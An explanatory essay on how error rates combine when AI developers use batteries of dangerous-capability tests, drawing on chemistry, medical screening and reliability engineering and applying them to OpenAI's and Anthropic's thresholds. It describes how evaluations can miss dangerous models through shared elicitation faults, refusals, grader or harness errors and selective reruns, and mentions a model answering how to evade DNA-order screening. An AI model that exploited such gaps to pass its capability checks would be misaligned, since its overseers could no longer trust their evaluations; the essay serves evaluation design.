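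The tiny figure is probably a calculation error. The plant calculates the platinum content by subtracting the rhodium and impurities from 100%, rather than measuring it. Suppose a batch contains 7.28% rhodium, just under the 7.3% minimum, but the instrument reads 7.32%. The calculated platinum content is then about 92.6%, within its range of 92.2% to 92.8%, so the platinum limit doesn't reveal the mistake. The impurity limits don't reveal it either, since a typical batch has less than half the permitted amount. Using only rhodium and total impurities, the guide calculates a risk of about 1 in 200, or one bad batch accepted every four years at this plant. Pennecchi, Kuselman and Hibbert (2023), in a second *IUPAC/CITAC Guide*, simulated the same alloy with limits on platinum, rhodium and total impurities and also got about 1 in 200.

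The second guide deals with this kind of link, which it calls a mass-balance constraint because the components have to add up to 100%. Its simplest case is potassium iodate for use as a reference chemical, which must be at least 99.9% pure and so may contain at most 0.1% impurities. These two limits are the same requirement. If a laboratory measures the purity and gets the impurities by subtraction, the total risk equals the particular risk. If it measures both with separate methods, it has two tests of one property.

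Pennecchi and colleagues point out that the limits can't be reduced to one in this way when there are three or more components. In their example, a sausage may contain up to 53% fat, 40% moisture and 5% salt, and must contain at least 15% protein. Because the components must total 100%, a sausage with the maximum fat, moisture and salt would have only 2% protein. The fixed total rules out some combinations, but the producer still has to check more than one component.

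### Requiring proof for every property

The alcohol example accepts any batch whose measurements are on the right side of the limits. A stricter inspector could demand good evidence that each component complies. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, analysed this approach, now known as the intersection-union test. Berger thought it almost too simple to be new but couldn't find it in the literature. For a false-pass rate of at most 5%, it works like this:

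1. A product is acceptable only if every property meets its standard. If even one property doesn't, the product is bad.
2. The inspector starts from the assumption that the product is bad and needs evidence to conclude otherwise.
3. Each property has its own test. If the property doesn't meet its standard, the test wrongly clears it at most 5% of the time, whatever the other properties are like.
4. The inspector accepts the product only if every test clears its property.

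In any bad product, at least one property, say fire resistance, doesn't meet the standard. The inspector can accept the product only if the fire test wrongly clears it, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other tests must also clear it, which can't make acceptance more likely. So the false-pass rate is at most 5%, no matter how many properties there are or how their tests' errors are related.

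Testing each requirement separately is useful when nobody can model how the errors are related. Berger's example is a standard for upholstery fabric with nine requirements, including a breaking strength of 50 pounds, 15,000 cycles of abrasion, four kinds of colour-fastness and a flammability test. Some of the results are continuous measurements, others are counts, and some are probably correlated. A realistic joint model of all nine would be very difficult to build, but each one is easy to test on its own.

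The inspector can run each of the nine tests at the full 5% level, without dividing the 5% among them as the Bonferroni correction would. But the individual tests can't be looser than that. Berger shows that under mild conditions the false-pass rate reaches 5% in the worst case, when one property just misses its standard and all the others are excellent.

Applied to a threshold, the inspector's procedure is an any-of rule, in which the developer declares the threshold crossed unless it has ruled out every condition. The guarantee is weaker than the any-of results for a single capability, where each extra test gives another chance to catch a dangerous model. Here the overall false-pass rate can be as high as that of the least reliable test. If a developer has excellent tests for three conditions but its test for a fourth misses 60% of cases, it may miss up to 60% of the models that meet only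 the fourth condition, or all of them if it doesn't test for that condition.

The guarantee leads to a high rate of false alarms. To show with 5% error that a component is above its limit, a laboratory needs a measured value about 1.645 standard uncertainties above it. For the denatured alcohol, the measured values must be at least 3.08 litres of isopropyl alcohol, 3.12 litres of methyl ethyl ketone and 1.12 grams of denatonium benzoate. The batch in the table would fail on the last two. A compliant batch that contains exactly 3.15 litres of each of the first two components and 1.10 grams of the third passes 91% of the time when customs compares the measurements directly with the limits, but only 26% of the time under the stricter rule.

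Saikali and Berger (1998), in *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, acknowledge that intersection-union tests often have poor power, which here means they often fail to clear good products. For two independent properties, they found tests that clear more good products with the same 5% limit on false passes. But these tests can reject a product because one of its results improved. Each property's p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the property were exactly at its limit, so smaller values are stronger evidence. One of the new tests accepts a product with p-values of 0.08 and 0.07, but rejects it if the 0.07 improves to 0.03. The mathematics is correct, but a developer would struggle to explain to a regulator why a model lost its clearance after doing better on a safety test. Under certain conditions, Berger's original rule is the most powerful of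 those that never penalise better results.

### Why 18.5% and 5% can both be right

With four properties, the IUPAC/CITAC calculation gives an 18.5% risk of a wrong acceptance, which is the chance that a product is bad once it has passed. Berger's rule limits a different risk, the share of bad products that pass, to at most 5%.

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests 10,000 AI models for four dangerous conditions, any one of which is enough to cross a threshold. Half of the models meet each condition, independently of the others, so 9,375 models meet at least one and 625 meet none. Each condition has its own test, with a 5% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate. The developer clears a model only if all four tests are negative.

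The battery clears 509 of the 625 harmless models and 116 of the 9,375 dangerous ones. Its false-pass rate is therefore 1.2%, well within Berger's limit. But it clears 625 models in total, and 18.6% of them are dangerous.

The second figure depends heavily on how common the dangerous conditions are:

| Share of models that meet each condition | Dangerous models that the battery clears | Cleared models that are dangerous |
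|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| 90% | 0.03% | 79% |

After clearing a model, a developer would most like to know the figure in the last column. Calculating it requires the tests' error rates and an estimate, made before any testing, of how likely the model is to be dangerous. Berger's guarantee requires only the error rates, so the developer has one less quantity to guess, although the error rates are also mostly guesses for AI evaluations.

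The table also suggests that the same battery becomes less trustworthy over time, because more models will meet at least one condition as they become more capable. Even if a developer's tests keep the same error rates and its false-pass rate stays below 5%, a growing share of its clearances could be wrong.

### Either/or thresholds

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has two conditions, which we call the exploit condition and the attack condition. A model meets the exploit condition if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It meets the attack condition if it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

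OpenAI can declare the threshold crossed by establishing either condition, but it would have to rule out both to clear a model. The evidence it published when it judged Astra to be Critical was mostly about exploits. The conditions overlap, since a model that is good at finding flaws will probably also be good at attacks. But they are separate facts, unlike the purity and impurities of potassium iodate, which are two descriptions of the same fact. A model could carry out a new kind of attack with stolen passwords and deceptive emails, without discovering any software flaws, so poor results on exploit tests don't rule out the attack condition.

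Suppose a developer has five tests for each of the two conditions, all independent and with the error rates we have been using. If it applied the 2-of-5 rule to each condition and declared the threshold crossed when either count reached two, it would miss at most 0.67% of dangerous models and falsely flag 4.5% of harmless ones. If it instead pooled the ten tests and required four positives, the same proportion, it would miss 21.5% of the models that meet only one condition. Nearly all the tests for the other condition would correctly be negative, but by pooling them the developer would be counting those results as evidence that the model was safe.

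Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development, in version 3.4 of its policy, has a more complicated structure. Anthropic considers a model to have crossed it in either of two cases:

- **Replacement:** its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- **Acceleration:** AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because of automated research. This requires both (a) that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, and (b) that automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

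Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. The policy gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two such years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. The new rate has to be double the higher of two rates, the one Anthropic would have expected and the fastest sustained one it has seen without significant help from AI.

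To clear a model, Anthropic has to rule out both replacement and acceleration. Acceleration requires both (a) and (b), so Anthropic can rule it out by ruling out either one, which gives it two chances to make a mistake. If acceleration has happened and Anthropic wrongly rules out each part 5% of the time, it will wrongly rule out at least one of them up to 10% of the time. To return to 5%, it could limit the error rate for each part to 2.5% or decide in advance which part it will rely on.

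| Threshold | Enough to declare it crossed | Needed to clear a model | Highest false-pass rate if each part has a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | Exploit or attack condition | Both conditions ruled out | 5% |
| Anthropic, automated research and development | Replacement, or both parts of acceleration | Replacement ruled out, and at least one part of acceleration ruled out | 10% |

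Requiring both parts also makes false alarms rarer, but this protection is weakest in the case most likely to be disputed, when progress really does double while the company is also buying far more computing power and hiring more researchers. Part (a) is then true, so the verdict on acceleration depends entirely on part (b), which is much harder to measure. The policy only requires automation to be a "plausible" cause, which would be difficult to rule out in a company whose AI models already do much of the research.

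For the threshold as a whole, however, the policy puts the burden of proof on showing that the threshold has been met. Anthropic will consider it met "if we determine" that replacement or acceleration has occurred. Read literally, this means a model counts as below the threshold while the question is open. Berger's inspector, by contrast, treats a product as bad until it has passed every test. The 5% and 10% limits in the table hold only for a developer that follows the inspector's rule.

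## Tests in stages and repeated tests

The calculations so far assume that a developer runs every test on every model. But developers often start with the tests that need only computing time, then use the results to decide whether to run the ones that occupy experts for weeks. Doctors do the same when they order a blood test for many patients and a biopsy for the few who test positive.

Testing in stages saves money, but it doesn't create a new kind of rule. Suppose a developer runs a second test only on the models that test positive on the first, and declares the threshold crossed if the second is positive too. This is an all-of rule, because a model needs two positives to be declared over the threshold. The models that skip the second test have already tested negative, so a second result couldn't change their verdict. If the developer instead retests only the negatives, one positive at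 either stage is enough, and the procedure is an any-of rule.

### A screen and a confirming test

Take 2,000 models, 200 of them dangerous. A cheap screen has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, and an expensive confirming test has 90% and 95%. If their errors are independent, the two stages sort the models like this:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative on the screen, so cleared | 10 | 1,260 | 1,270 |
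| Positive on the screen, then cleared by the confirming test | 19 | 513 | 532 |
| Positive on both, so declared over the threshold | 171 | 27 | 198 |
| **All models** | **200** | **1,800** | **2,000** |

The two stages together catch 171 of 200 dangerous models, a sensitivity of 85.5%, and falsely flag 27 of 1,800 harmless ones, or 1.5%. That false-alarm rate is much lower than the screen's 30%, but the sequence catches fewer dangerous models than either test would alone. The ten dangerous models that the screen missed never reach the confirming test, so even a perfect confirming test could not raise the overall sensitivity above 95%.

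If the confirming test costs 50 times as much as the screen, running both on all 2,000 models costs as much as 102,000 screens. Running the confirming test only on the 730 models that screen positive reduces the total to the cost of 38,500 screens without changing any model's verdict. Running the confirming test first would also leave the verdicts unchanged, but it would save almost nothing, because all 2,000 models would take the expensive test.

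Retesting the 1,270 negatives instead would find nine of the ten missed models and falsely flag 63 more harmless ones. Sensitivity would be 99.5% and the false-alarm rate 33.5%.

A developer who wants to keep the confirming stage but miss fewer models can lower the screen's cut-off. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, as in the earlier examples, a cut-off that raises the screen's sensitivity to 99% also raises its false-alarm rate to 56%. The second stage removes most of those false alarms, so the overall false-alarm rate is 2.8%, with an overall sensitivity of 89.1%. The main drawback is that 1,210 models need the expensive test instead of 730.

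The table also shows that 3.6% of the models cleared after testing positive and then negative are dangerous, compared with 0.8% of those that the screen cleared. Something similar happened in the NHS-Galleri trial of a blood test for many types of cancer. According to *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, 303 participants had first-round results that counted as false positives, and 54 of them (17.8%) were diagnosed with cancer during the next two rounds. Some of these cancers may have been new, but the follow-up investigations probably missed others. A developer that clears a model after a positive screen therefore has reason to keep watching it.

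### Three tests for HIV

HIV programmes confirm positive results on a very large scale. Before 2019, the World Health Organization recommended two consecutive positive tests for a diagnosis in countries where more than 5% of people had HIV, and three elsewhere (World Health Organization, 2023). Since then, it has encouraged countries to use three.

The number of tests needed depends on how common the infection is. Suppose each test misses 1% of infected people and wrongly flags 2% of uninfected ones, with independent errors. If 5% of people are infected, a diagnosis based on two positive results is wrong about once in 130 cases. If only 1% are infected, it is wrong about once in 26, because there are more uninfected people for each infected person. Requiring a third positive result lowers this to about one in 1,200.

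The third test adds little to the total cost because few people need it. If 1% of 100,000 people are infected, about 2,970 take the second test and 1,020 take the third, so the third adds only 1% to the number of tests. A cost analysis found that the extra test had no substantial effect on costs, and CQUIN (2024), a network of national HIV programmes, gives the same explanation for this in a question-and-answer document. The first test accounts for most of the spending because everyone takes it.

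The extra test does lead to more missed infections. If every negative were final, two tests in our example would miss 20 of the 1,000 infected people and three would miss 30. Programmes may accept this because a false diagnosis can put a healthy person on lifelong treatment. For a developer screening for a dangerous capability, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, so the developer shouldn't copy the three-test sequence just because it is well established.

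### When the second test repeats the first one's mistakes

All these figures assume independent errors, and this assumption matters even more when the second test is a repeat of the first. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with 1,309 patients in Oxford who had symptoms of bowel disease and took the same test for traces of blood in stool twice. Ten had colorectal cancer.

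Since all the patients took both tests, we can work out what each staged rule would have done. We calculate the expected number of false alarms by assuming that the second test has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it.

| Rule | False alarms expected if independent | False alarms observed | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | – | 9.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Retest the negatives (any-of) | 18.9% | 13.6% | 1 of 10 |
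| Retest the positives (all-of) | 1.0% | 4.9% | 2 of 10 |

Retesting the positives halved the false alarms, but it would have cut them by nine-tenths if the two tests' errors had been independent. The cause of the first false positive, such as bleeding from a harmless condition, was probably often still present at the second test. With independent errors, retesting the negatives would have caught nearly every cancer, but it caught no additional ones. The figures for missed cancers are very uncertain because there were only ten cancers, but the figures for false alarms come from 1,299 patients.

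Fanshawe and colleagues used the data to illustrate a review of statistical methods for tests in sequence. They started from 18 papers they already knew, searched five statistics journals, and then followed citations in both directions. The methods fall into five groups. The first combines the results of tests that every patient takes, and the second estimates how the tests' errors are related when only some patients go on to the later tests. The third deals with repeated screening of the same people, the fourth with reference tests that are imperfect or missing, and the fifth with pooling several studies. They warn that even with complex methods, studies of this kind can support only a few estimates without simplifying assumptions.

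*Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* (Shinkins, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 22 official British assessments of whether a diagnostic test was worth its cost. Sixteen modelled a combination of tests. Most of these either assumed that the tests were independent or did not discuss whether they were, and only two checked how much the assumption mattered. If official assessors with access to patient data usually don't examine whether tests are independent, we should not assume that AI developers have done so unless they say they have.

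### The misses that nobody sees

Staged testing also makes it hard to find out how good the first stage is. Suppose a developer correctly determines which of the 730 models flagged by the screen are dangerous, but never rechecks the 1,270 that the screen cleared. The developer will know of 190 dangerous models, all flagged by the screen, so the screen's sensitivity will appear to be 100% even though it missed ten dangerous models.

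Medical researchers call this verification bias. It is weaker, but still present, if the developer checks only some of the negatives. Suppose the developer investigates a random tenth of the negatives, 127 models, and finds one dangerous and 126 harmless. Among all the investigated models, the screen flagged 190 of 191 dangerous ones, or 99.5%, and cleared 126 of 666 harmless ones, or 19%. The first figure is too high an estimate of sensitivity, and the second is far below the true specificity of 70%.

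The correction is easy when the sample is random. Each investigated negative stands for ten, so the developer should count ten missed models and 1,260 correctly cleared ones, which recovers the true rates of 95% and 70%. But about one time in three, a random tenth of the negatives would contain none of the ten missed models, and the developer would still believe that its screen missed nothing.

The Oxford data may have a version of this problem. Doctors refer patients with a positive stool test for colonoscopy, but a cancer in someone who tested negative may not appear in the hospital records the study used. When Fanshawe and colleagues allowed for cancers missing from the records, their estimate of the test's sensitivity fell from 90% to 82%, with a plausible range of 57% to 96%. They call these results illustrative because the results depend on assumptions about the records.

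### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's framework has two tiers of capability tests. Every model it covers takes the automated "scalable evaluations". "Deep dives" are slower and include attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies with human participants, and assessments by outside organisations. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needs tests that can keep up. The deep dives check that the automated tests are "measuring the right things".

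Under the framework, if no automated test reaches its cut-off, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. When at least one test does, the group can declare the threshold crossed at once or ask for a deep dive. If it always asked for a deep dive and cleared the model whenever the result was negative, the two tiers would form an all-of rule. If it always declared the threshold crossed at once, the deep dives would not affect the error rates. The framework leaves the choice to the group, so nobody can calculate the error rates of the two tiers from the text alone.

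OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, shows how this worked in three cases.

Most of the automated tests for the High threshold in biology were positive. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution and noted that laboratory studies might later change this conclusion. Because safeguards are already in place, the confirming stage can only remove them. A slow study is therefore somewhat inconvenient for the company but doesn't leave a dangerous model unprotected.

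In cybersecurity, OpenAI also acted before it had finished testing. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Further automated tests and expert-led assessments then supported the Critical finding. In the expert-led assessments, specialists supervised Astra while it attacked a browser and an operating system, but they were not allowed to give it ideas.

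Astra did not reach the cut-off on any of the four current automated tests for the Critical threshold in biology, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to be treated as Critical. OpenAI says it is difficult to set a cut-off for three of the four tests, and it chose preliminary values with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts. If the cut-offs are too high, the screen will clear dangerous models. An error would be hardest to notice here, because no deep dive would follow to reveal it.

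Deep dives can expose this kind of error only if OpenAI runs some of them on models that the automated tests have cleared. The framework allows this and calls for "periodic deeper dives" to validate the automated tests, but it doesn't specify how OpenAI should choose the models. Choosing them on a fixed schedule, whatever the automated tests show, would give the company a chance to find models that the tests wrongly cleared. Outside testers already do some of this checking. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests on Astra. In one of them, the model's answer on how to evade the screening of DNA orders was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks, though its experts doubted whether the method would be efficient or reliable in practice.

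### False alarms that build up over time

A developer may also repeat a whole battery on successive models or on successive checkpoints (versions of one model saved during training). If a single positive at any time triggers safeguards, this is an any-of rule applied over time, and false alarms accumulate.

Croswell, Kramer and colleagues (2009), in *Cumulative incidence of false-positive results in repeated, multimodal cancer screening*, measured this accumulation in a large American trial of screening for prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer. The table gives the share of participants who had received at least one false positive:

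| Number of tests taken | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 36.7% | 26.2% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 35.4% |
| 14 | 60.4% | 48.8% |

The cumulative false-alarm rates after 14 tests are what independent tests would produce if each had a false-alarm rate of 6.4% for men and 4.7% for women. Most men can therefore get at least one false alarm even when each test has a low false-alarm rate. The cumulative risk of an invasive procedure because of a false positive was 28.5% for men and 22.1% for women.

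The risk of a false positive can be higher still over a lifetime. White and Algeri (2023) combined 116 studies of screening for five cancers and six sexually transmitted diseases in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*. They estimated that a healthy American woman who follows the official screening schedule has an 85.5% chance of at least one false positive, compared with 38.9% for a man who does not have prostate screening. The women's figure is higher mostly because women are often tested for breast and cervical cancer.

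White and Algeri assume that each round of screening is independent and has the same false-alarm rate, but later rounds can differ from the first. In *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, a study of mammography, 4.1% of women had a false positive at their first visit. At that rate, 34% would have had at least one false positive after ten visits. The actual figure was 18.2%, because the rate fell to about 2% at the second visit and stayed near or below that.

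If an AI developer tests a harmless model ten times, and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests of successive checkpoints usually use the same questions, and the checkpoints are similar, so the errors will tend to coincide and the true figure is probably lower. The limits given earlier put it between 5% and 50%.

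The developer could wait for two positives in a row before declaring the threshold crossed. If the tests are independent, this reduces the chance of a false alarm over ten checkpoints from 40% to about 2%. But models usually become more capable during training, and the rule would nearly always miss a model that crosses the threshold just before the last checkpoint, because it can produce only one correct positive. It would be safer to apply safeguards after the first positive and use the next checkpoint to decide whether to keep them.

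### Rerunning only the unwelcome results

Suppose a developer gets a positive result, suspects a fault, and runs the test again. If the second result is negative, it keeps that one. It never reruns a negative. This is the confirming procedure again, though the developer may think of it as checking for mistakes. With our usual test, which has a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% false-pass rate, independent reruns would have these effects:

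| What the developer reruns | False-alarm rate | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 20% |
| Positives, once | 0.25% | 36% |
| Positives, up to twice | 0.01% | 48.8% |
| Negatives, once | 9.75% | 4% |

This can happen even when the developer is honest. A positive result can delay a release by weeks, so people will look harder for bugs in it than in a negative result.

Rerunning positives is sometimes a reasonable policy. If a developer reruns each positive once in the five-test any-of battery, the false-alarm rate falls from 22.6% to 1.2% and the false-pass rate rises from 0.03% to 0.6%. Both rates are slightly better than the 2-of-5 rule's, though the reruns require some extra testing. But an outsider who knows only the single-test error rates and the any-of rule would think the battery misses 0.03% of dangerous models, when it misses about 19 times as many. And if the reruns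 share errors, as the stool tests did, the developer will remove fewer false alarms than it expects.

OpenAI had good reasons to recheck some of Astra's positive results. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that it had seen some of them in training. In one task, the model had recalled a different flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra did well on that too. In the browser assessment, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that the target lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours.

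OpenAI also corrected results in the other direction. Astra scored 63% on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the cut-off of 80%, partly because it refused to answer many questions. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90% and made the result positive.

A developer can keep reruns from quietly changing the rule by deciding before testing which results it will repeat and how it will combine the runs, and then publishing every run. For example, it could run every test three times and take the majority result, which lowers both error rates if the runs are independent. A fault in the test justifies discarding a result, but the developer should then check the negative results for the same fault.

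## When the tests share their errors

A fault in one of a developer's tests may also be present in the others. If its engineers write poor prompts, every test that uses those prompts will underestimate the model, and five negative results will provide little more evidence than one. We calculated that the five-test any-of battery would miss only 0.03% of dangerous models by assuming that the tests err independently.

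### Why agreement is no proof of shared error

So far we have assumed that the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that among models on the same side of the threshold, an error on one test does not make an error on the other more or less likely. If it does on either side, the tests are conditionally dependent.

Without that restriction, any two good tests will tend to agree, because both detect the same thing. If half of all models are dangerous, the results of two of our usual tests (5% false alarms, 20% false passes) have a correlation of 0.58 even when their errors are independent. If both error rates were 1% and the errors were still independent, the correlation would be 0.96.

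Real data usually contain both kinds of agreement. In a textbook chapter, Newman and Kohn (2018), in *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, present results for 5,556 fetuses, 333 of which had Down syndrome. Doctors looked for two signs on an ultrasound scan, a thick layer of fluid at the back of the neck and a missing nasal bone. The table shows how often the nasal bone was missing:

| | Thick neck fluid | Normal neck fluid |
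|---|---|---|
| All fetuses | 28.1% | 3.4% |
| Fetuses with Down syndrome | 74.5% | 58.7% |
| Fetuses without it | 7.5% | 2.0% |

Among all fetuses, a missing nasal bone was eight times as common when the layer of neck fluid was thick. Much of this is because Down syndrome causes both signs. But the signs were also linked among fetuses without the syndrome, where both are false alarms. Thirty-six of these fetuses had both signs, while 12 would be expected if the errors were independent. Newman and Kohn think that some normal fetuses develop slowly, which affects both the neck fluid and the nasal bone.

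Tests often err together because they measure nearly the same thing, but they can also err together because some cases are harder than others. Newman and Kohn point out that if doctors define heart disease as an artery that is at least 70% blocked, most tests are more likely to miss a patient with a 71% blockage than one with a 98% blockage.

The same applies to models that are barely past a capability threshold. Suppose each test misses 35% of these models and 5% of those far past the threshold, and there are equally many of both. Each test still misses 20% of dangerous models on average. But five tests all miss 0.26% of them, eight times as many as under independence, even if the tests have no fault in common. (These misses probably do less harm than most, since the models are only just dangerous.)

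### The formula for two tests

Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, describe the dependence between two tests with a covariance term, *c*. If the tests have sensitivities *S*₁ and *S*₂, the four possible results for a dangerous model have these probabilities:

| | Second test positive | Second test negative |
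|---|---|---|
| **First test positive** | *S*₁*S*₂ + *c* | *S*₁(1 − *S*₂) − *c* |
| **First test negative** | (1 − *S*₁)*S*₂ − *c* | (1 − *S*₁)(1 − *S*₂) + *c* |

When *c* is zero, the tests are independent. A positive *c* moves probability from the results where the tests disagree to those where they agree, without changing either test's sensitivity.

The models that both tests catch can't outnumber those the weaker test catches, so *c* is at most the smaller sensitivity minus *S*₁*S*₂. If *c* is negative, the tests tend to miss different models. For good tests, its lowest possible value is −(1 − *S*₁)(1 − *S*₂), which occurs when they never miss the same model.

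For two tests with 80% sensitivity, *c* can therefore lie anywhere between −0.04 and 0.16:

| Covariance | Any-of: false passes (both tests miss) | All-of: false passes (at least one misses) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.04 (misses never coincide) | 0% | 40% |
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 36% |
| 0.08 | 12% | 28% |
| 0.16 (misses always coincide) | 20% | 20% |

The same formula applies to harmless models, with false-alarm rates in place of sensitivities and a separate covariance term. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, both falsely flag the same model 0.25% of the time when they are independent and up to 5% of the time when they are not. As this joint rate rises from 0.25% to 5%, the any-of rule's false-alarm rate falls from 9.75% to 5%.

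Positive dependence weakens the any-of rule's protection against false passes and the all-of rule's protection against false alarms. But it also reduces false alarms under the any-of rule and false passes under the all-of rule. In the Oxford study of repeated stool tests, the covariance among patients without cancer was about 0.04, roughly half its maximum.

A developer who uses an any-of rule should look for tests whose misses have low or negative covariance. A second test that catches the models the first one misses can be more useful than a more accurate test that misses the same ones.

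### Two hormone tests

Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues (1994), in *Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests*, measured how much the independence assumption distorts error rates. They gave several thyroid tests to 441 people with healthy thyroids and 112 with underactive ones. Two of the tests measure the hormone triiodothyronine. One measures the total amount in the blood, and the other only the part not bound to proteins.

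| | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Any-of: false passes | 7.6% | 17.4% |
| Any-of: false alarms | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| All-of: false passes | 48.4% | 38.3% |
| All-of: false alarms | 0.2% | 1.4% |

The better of the two tests misses 22.4% of patients on its own. If the two tests' errors were independent, counting a patient as positive when either test is positive would have cut this miss rate by two-thirds, but the actual reduction was less than a quarter.

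The all-of rule's false-alarm rate was seven times the expected rate, though only about six healthy people tested positive on both tests instead of one. The difference would matter for a rare disease. With 81 healthy people for every patient, 74% of those who tested positive on both would be ill if the tests were independent, but only 35% would be ill at the measured rates.

Chiecchio and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that doctors reject the independence assumption if the two tests' scores have a correlation above 0.3, or if the tests' sensitivities and specificities are below 95%. Their own data show how this rule could mislead. Among the healthy people, the correlation was 0.28 and both tests had a specificity of about 95%, so doctors following the rule would have kept the assumption. But only unusual scores cause false alarms, and they think the average correlation was a poor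 measure of how those scores were related.

### One fault behind several tests

Engineers have long dealt with shared errors, because several backup pumps don't make a nuclear plant much safer if one flood can disable them all. They call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several components, or here several tests, fail together. The beta-factor model, which is widely used to calculate the effect, assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, β, comes from a cause that disables every component at once, and that the rest are independent.

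Suppose that each of our five tests misses 20% of dangerous models, and that a quarter of those misses come from one shared fault:

1. The shared fault affects 25% of 20%, or 5%, of dangerous models. All five tests miss these.
2. For the other 95%, the tests err independently. Each misses 15.8% of them, which keeps its overall miss rate at 20%.
3. All five miss one of these other models with probability 0.158⁵, or about 0.01%.
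4. In total, all five tests miss 5.0% of dangerous models.

That is more than 150 times the 0.03% we calculated under independence. Nearly all of it comes from the first step, so the quality of the individual tests hardly matters once the shared fault is present.

The next table also assumes that a quarter of each test's false alarms have a shared cause.

| Positives required, out of 5 | False alarms: independent | False alarms: shared fault | False passes: independent | False passes: shared fault |
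|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-of) | 22.6% | 18.6% | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 0.67% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.3% | 26.3% | 22.1% |
| 5 (all-of) | 0.00003% | 1.3% | 67.2% | 59.8% |

The shared fault changes which rule looks best. When the tests' errors are independent, the any-of rule misses about a twentieth as many dangerous models as the 2-of-5 rule, which could justify its many false alarms. With the shared fault, it misses almost as many as the 2-of-5 rule and still flags seven times as many harmless models. The any-of rule is therefore harder to justify when a developer suspects a strong common cause, and looking for that cause becomes more worthwhile.

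More tests of the same kind don't help much. An any-of battery with this shared fault misses 7.4% of dangerous models with two tests, 5.4% with three and 5.0% with five, and its miss rate can never go below 5%. The majority rule has the same floor. With fifteen tests, it would miss 5.1% of dangerous models, compared with 0.4% if the tests were independent.

A test that doesn't have the shared fault can lower the miss rate below the floor. If the developer adds a sixth test that errs independently of the other five and catches 80% of dangerous models, the any-of battery misses 1.0% of them. Even an independent test that catches just 40% would lower the miss rate to 3.0%, which no number of better tests with the shared fault could do.

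All of this depends on β, which is hard to estimate. Engineers following the international standard IEC 61508 estimate it with a checklist about a system's design, implementation and operation, and the nuclear industry also has decades of failure records. AI developers have no comparable record of missed capabilities, but they can't treat β as zero just because they expect it to be small. If only 1% of each test's misses came from a shared fault, all five tests would still miss the same 0.23% of dangerous models, seven times as many as under independence.

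The model is also crude, since a real fault may affect three tests out of five, or all five to different degrees. More detailed versions give each group size its own probability, but they need more data.

### What AI tests have in common

Weak elicitation is an obvious candidate for a shared fault in AI test batteries. Elicitation means getting a model to perform its best, for example with better prompts, more tools or more computing time. If one team does this for the whole battery and overlooks a technique, every test score can be too low.

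Refusals can have the same effect. A model trained to decline dangerous requests may decline questions in several biology tests, and its scores will then be a poor measure of what it knows. This is why OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct answers on the laboratory test. Hiring outside testers doesn't solve the problem if they test the same version of the model.

Tests may also share a harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and records its answers. If the harness cuts off long answers or misreads their format, several scores can drop together. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran into this kind of problem when they compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier benchmarking project. Unlike HELM, they did not show the models worked examples before each question. This led to formatting problems on four benchmarks that required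 free-form answers to match a label exactly. On those four, their model rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25 with HELM's, compared with 0.74 on the other ten benchmarks. The comparison covered only three models, so the exact figures mean little, but one choice about prompts appears to have distorted the results of four benchmarks at once.

Many tests also use a language model to grade the answers, and a lenient or unreliable grader can affect all of them. Desai and colleagues compared how benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal rank models. Whether two benchmarks both used an AI grader predicted how similar their rankings were better than whether they measured the same concept. Similarly, a benchmark's rankings for gender bias were closer to its own rankings for racial bias than to another benchmark's rankings for gender bias.

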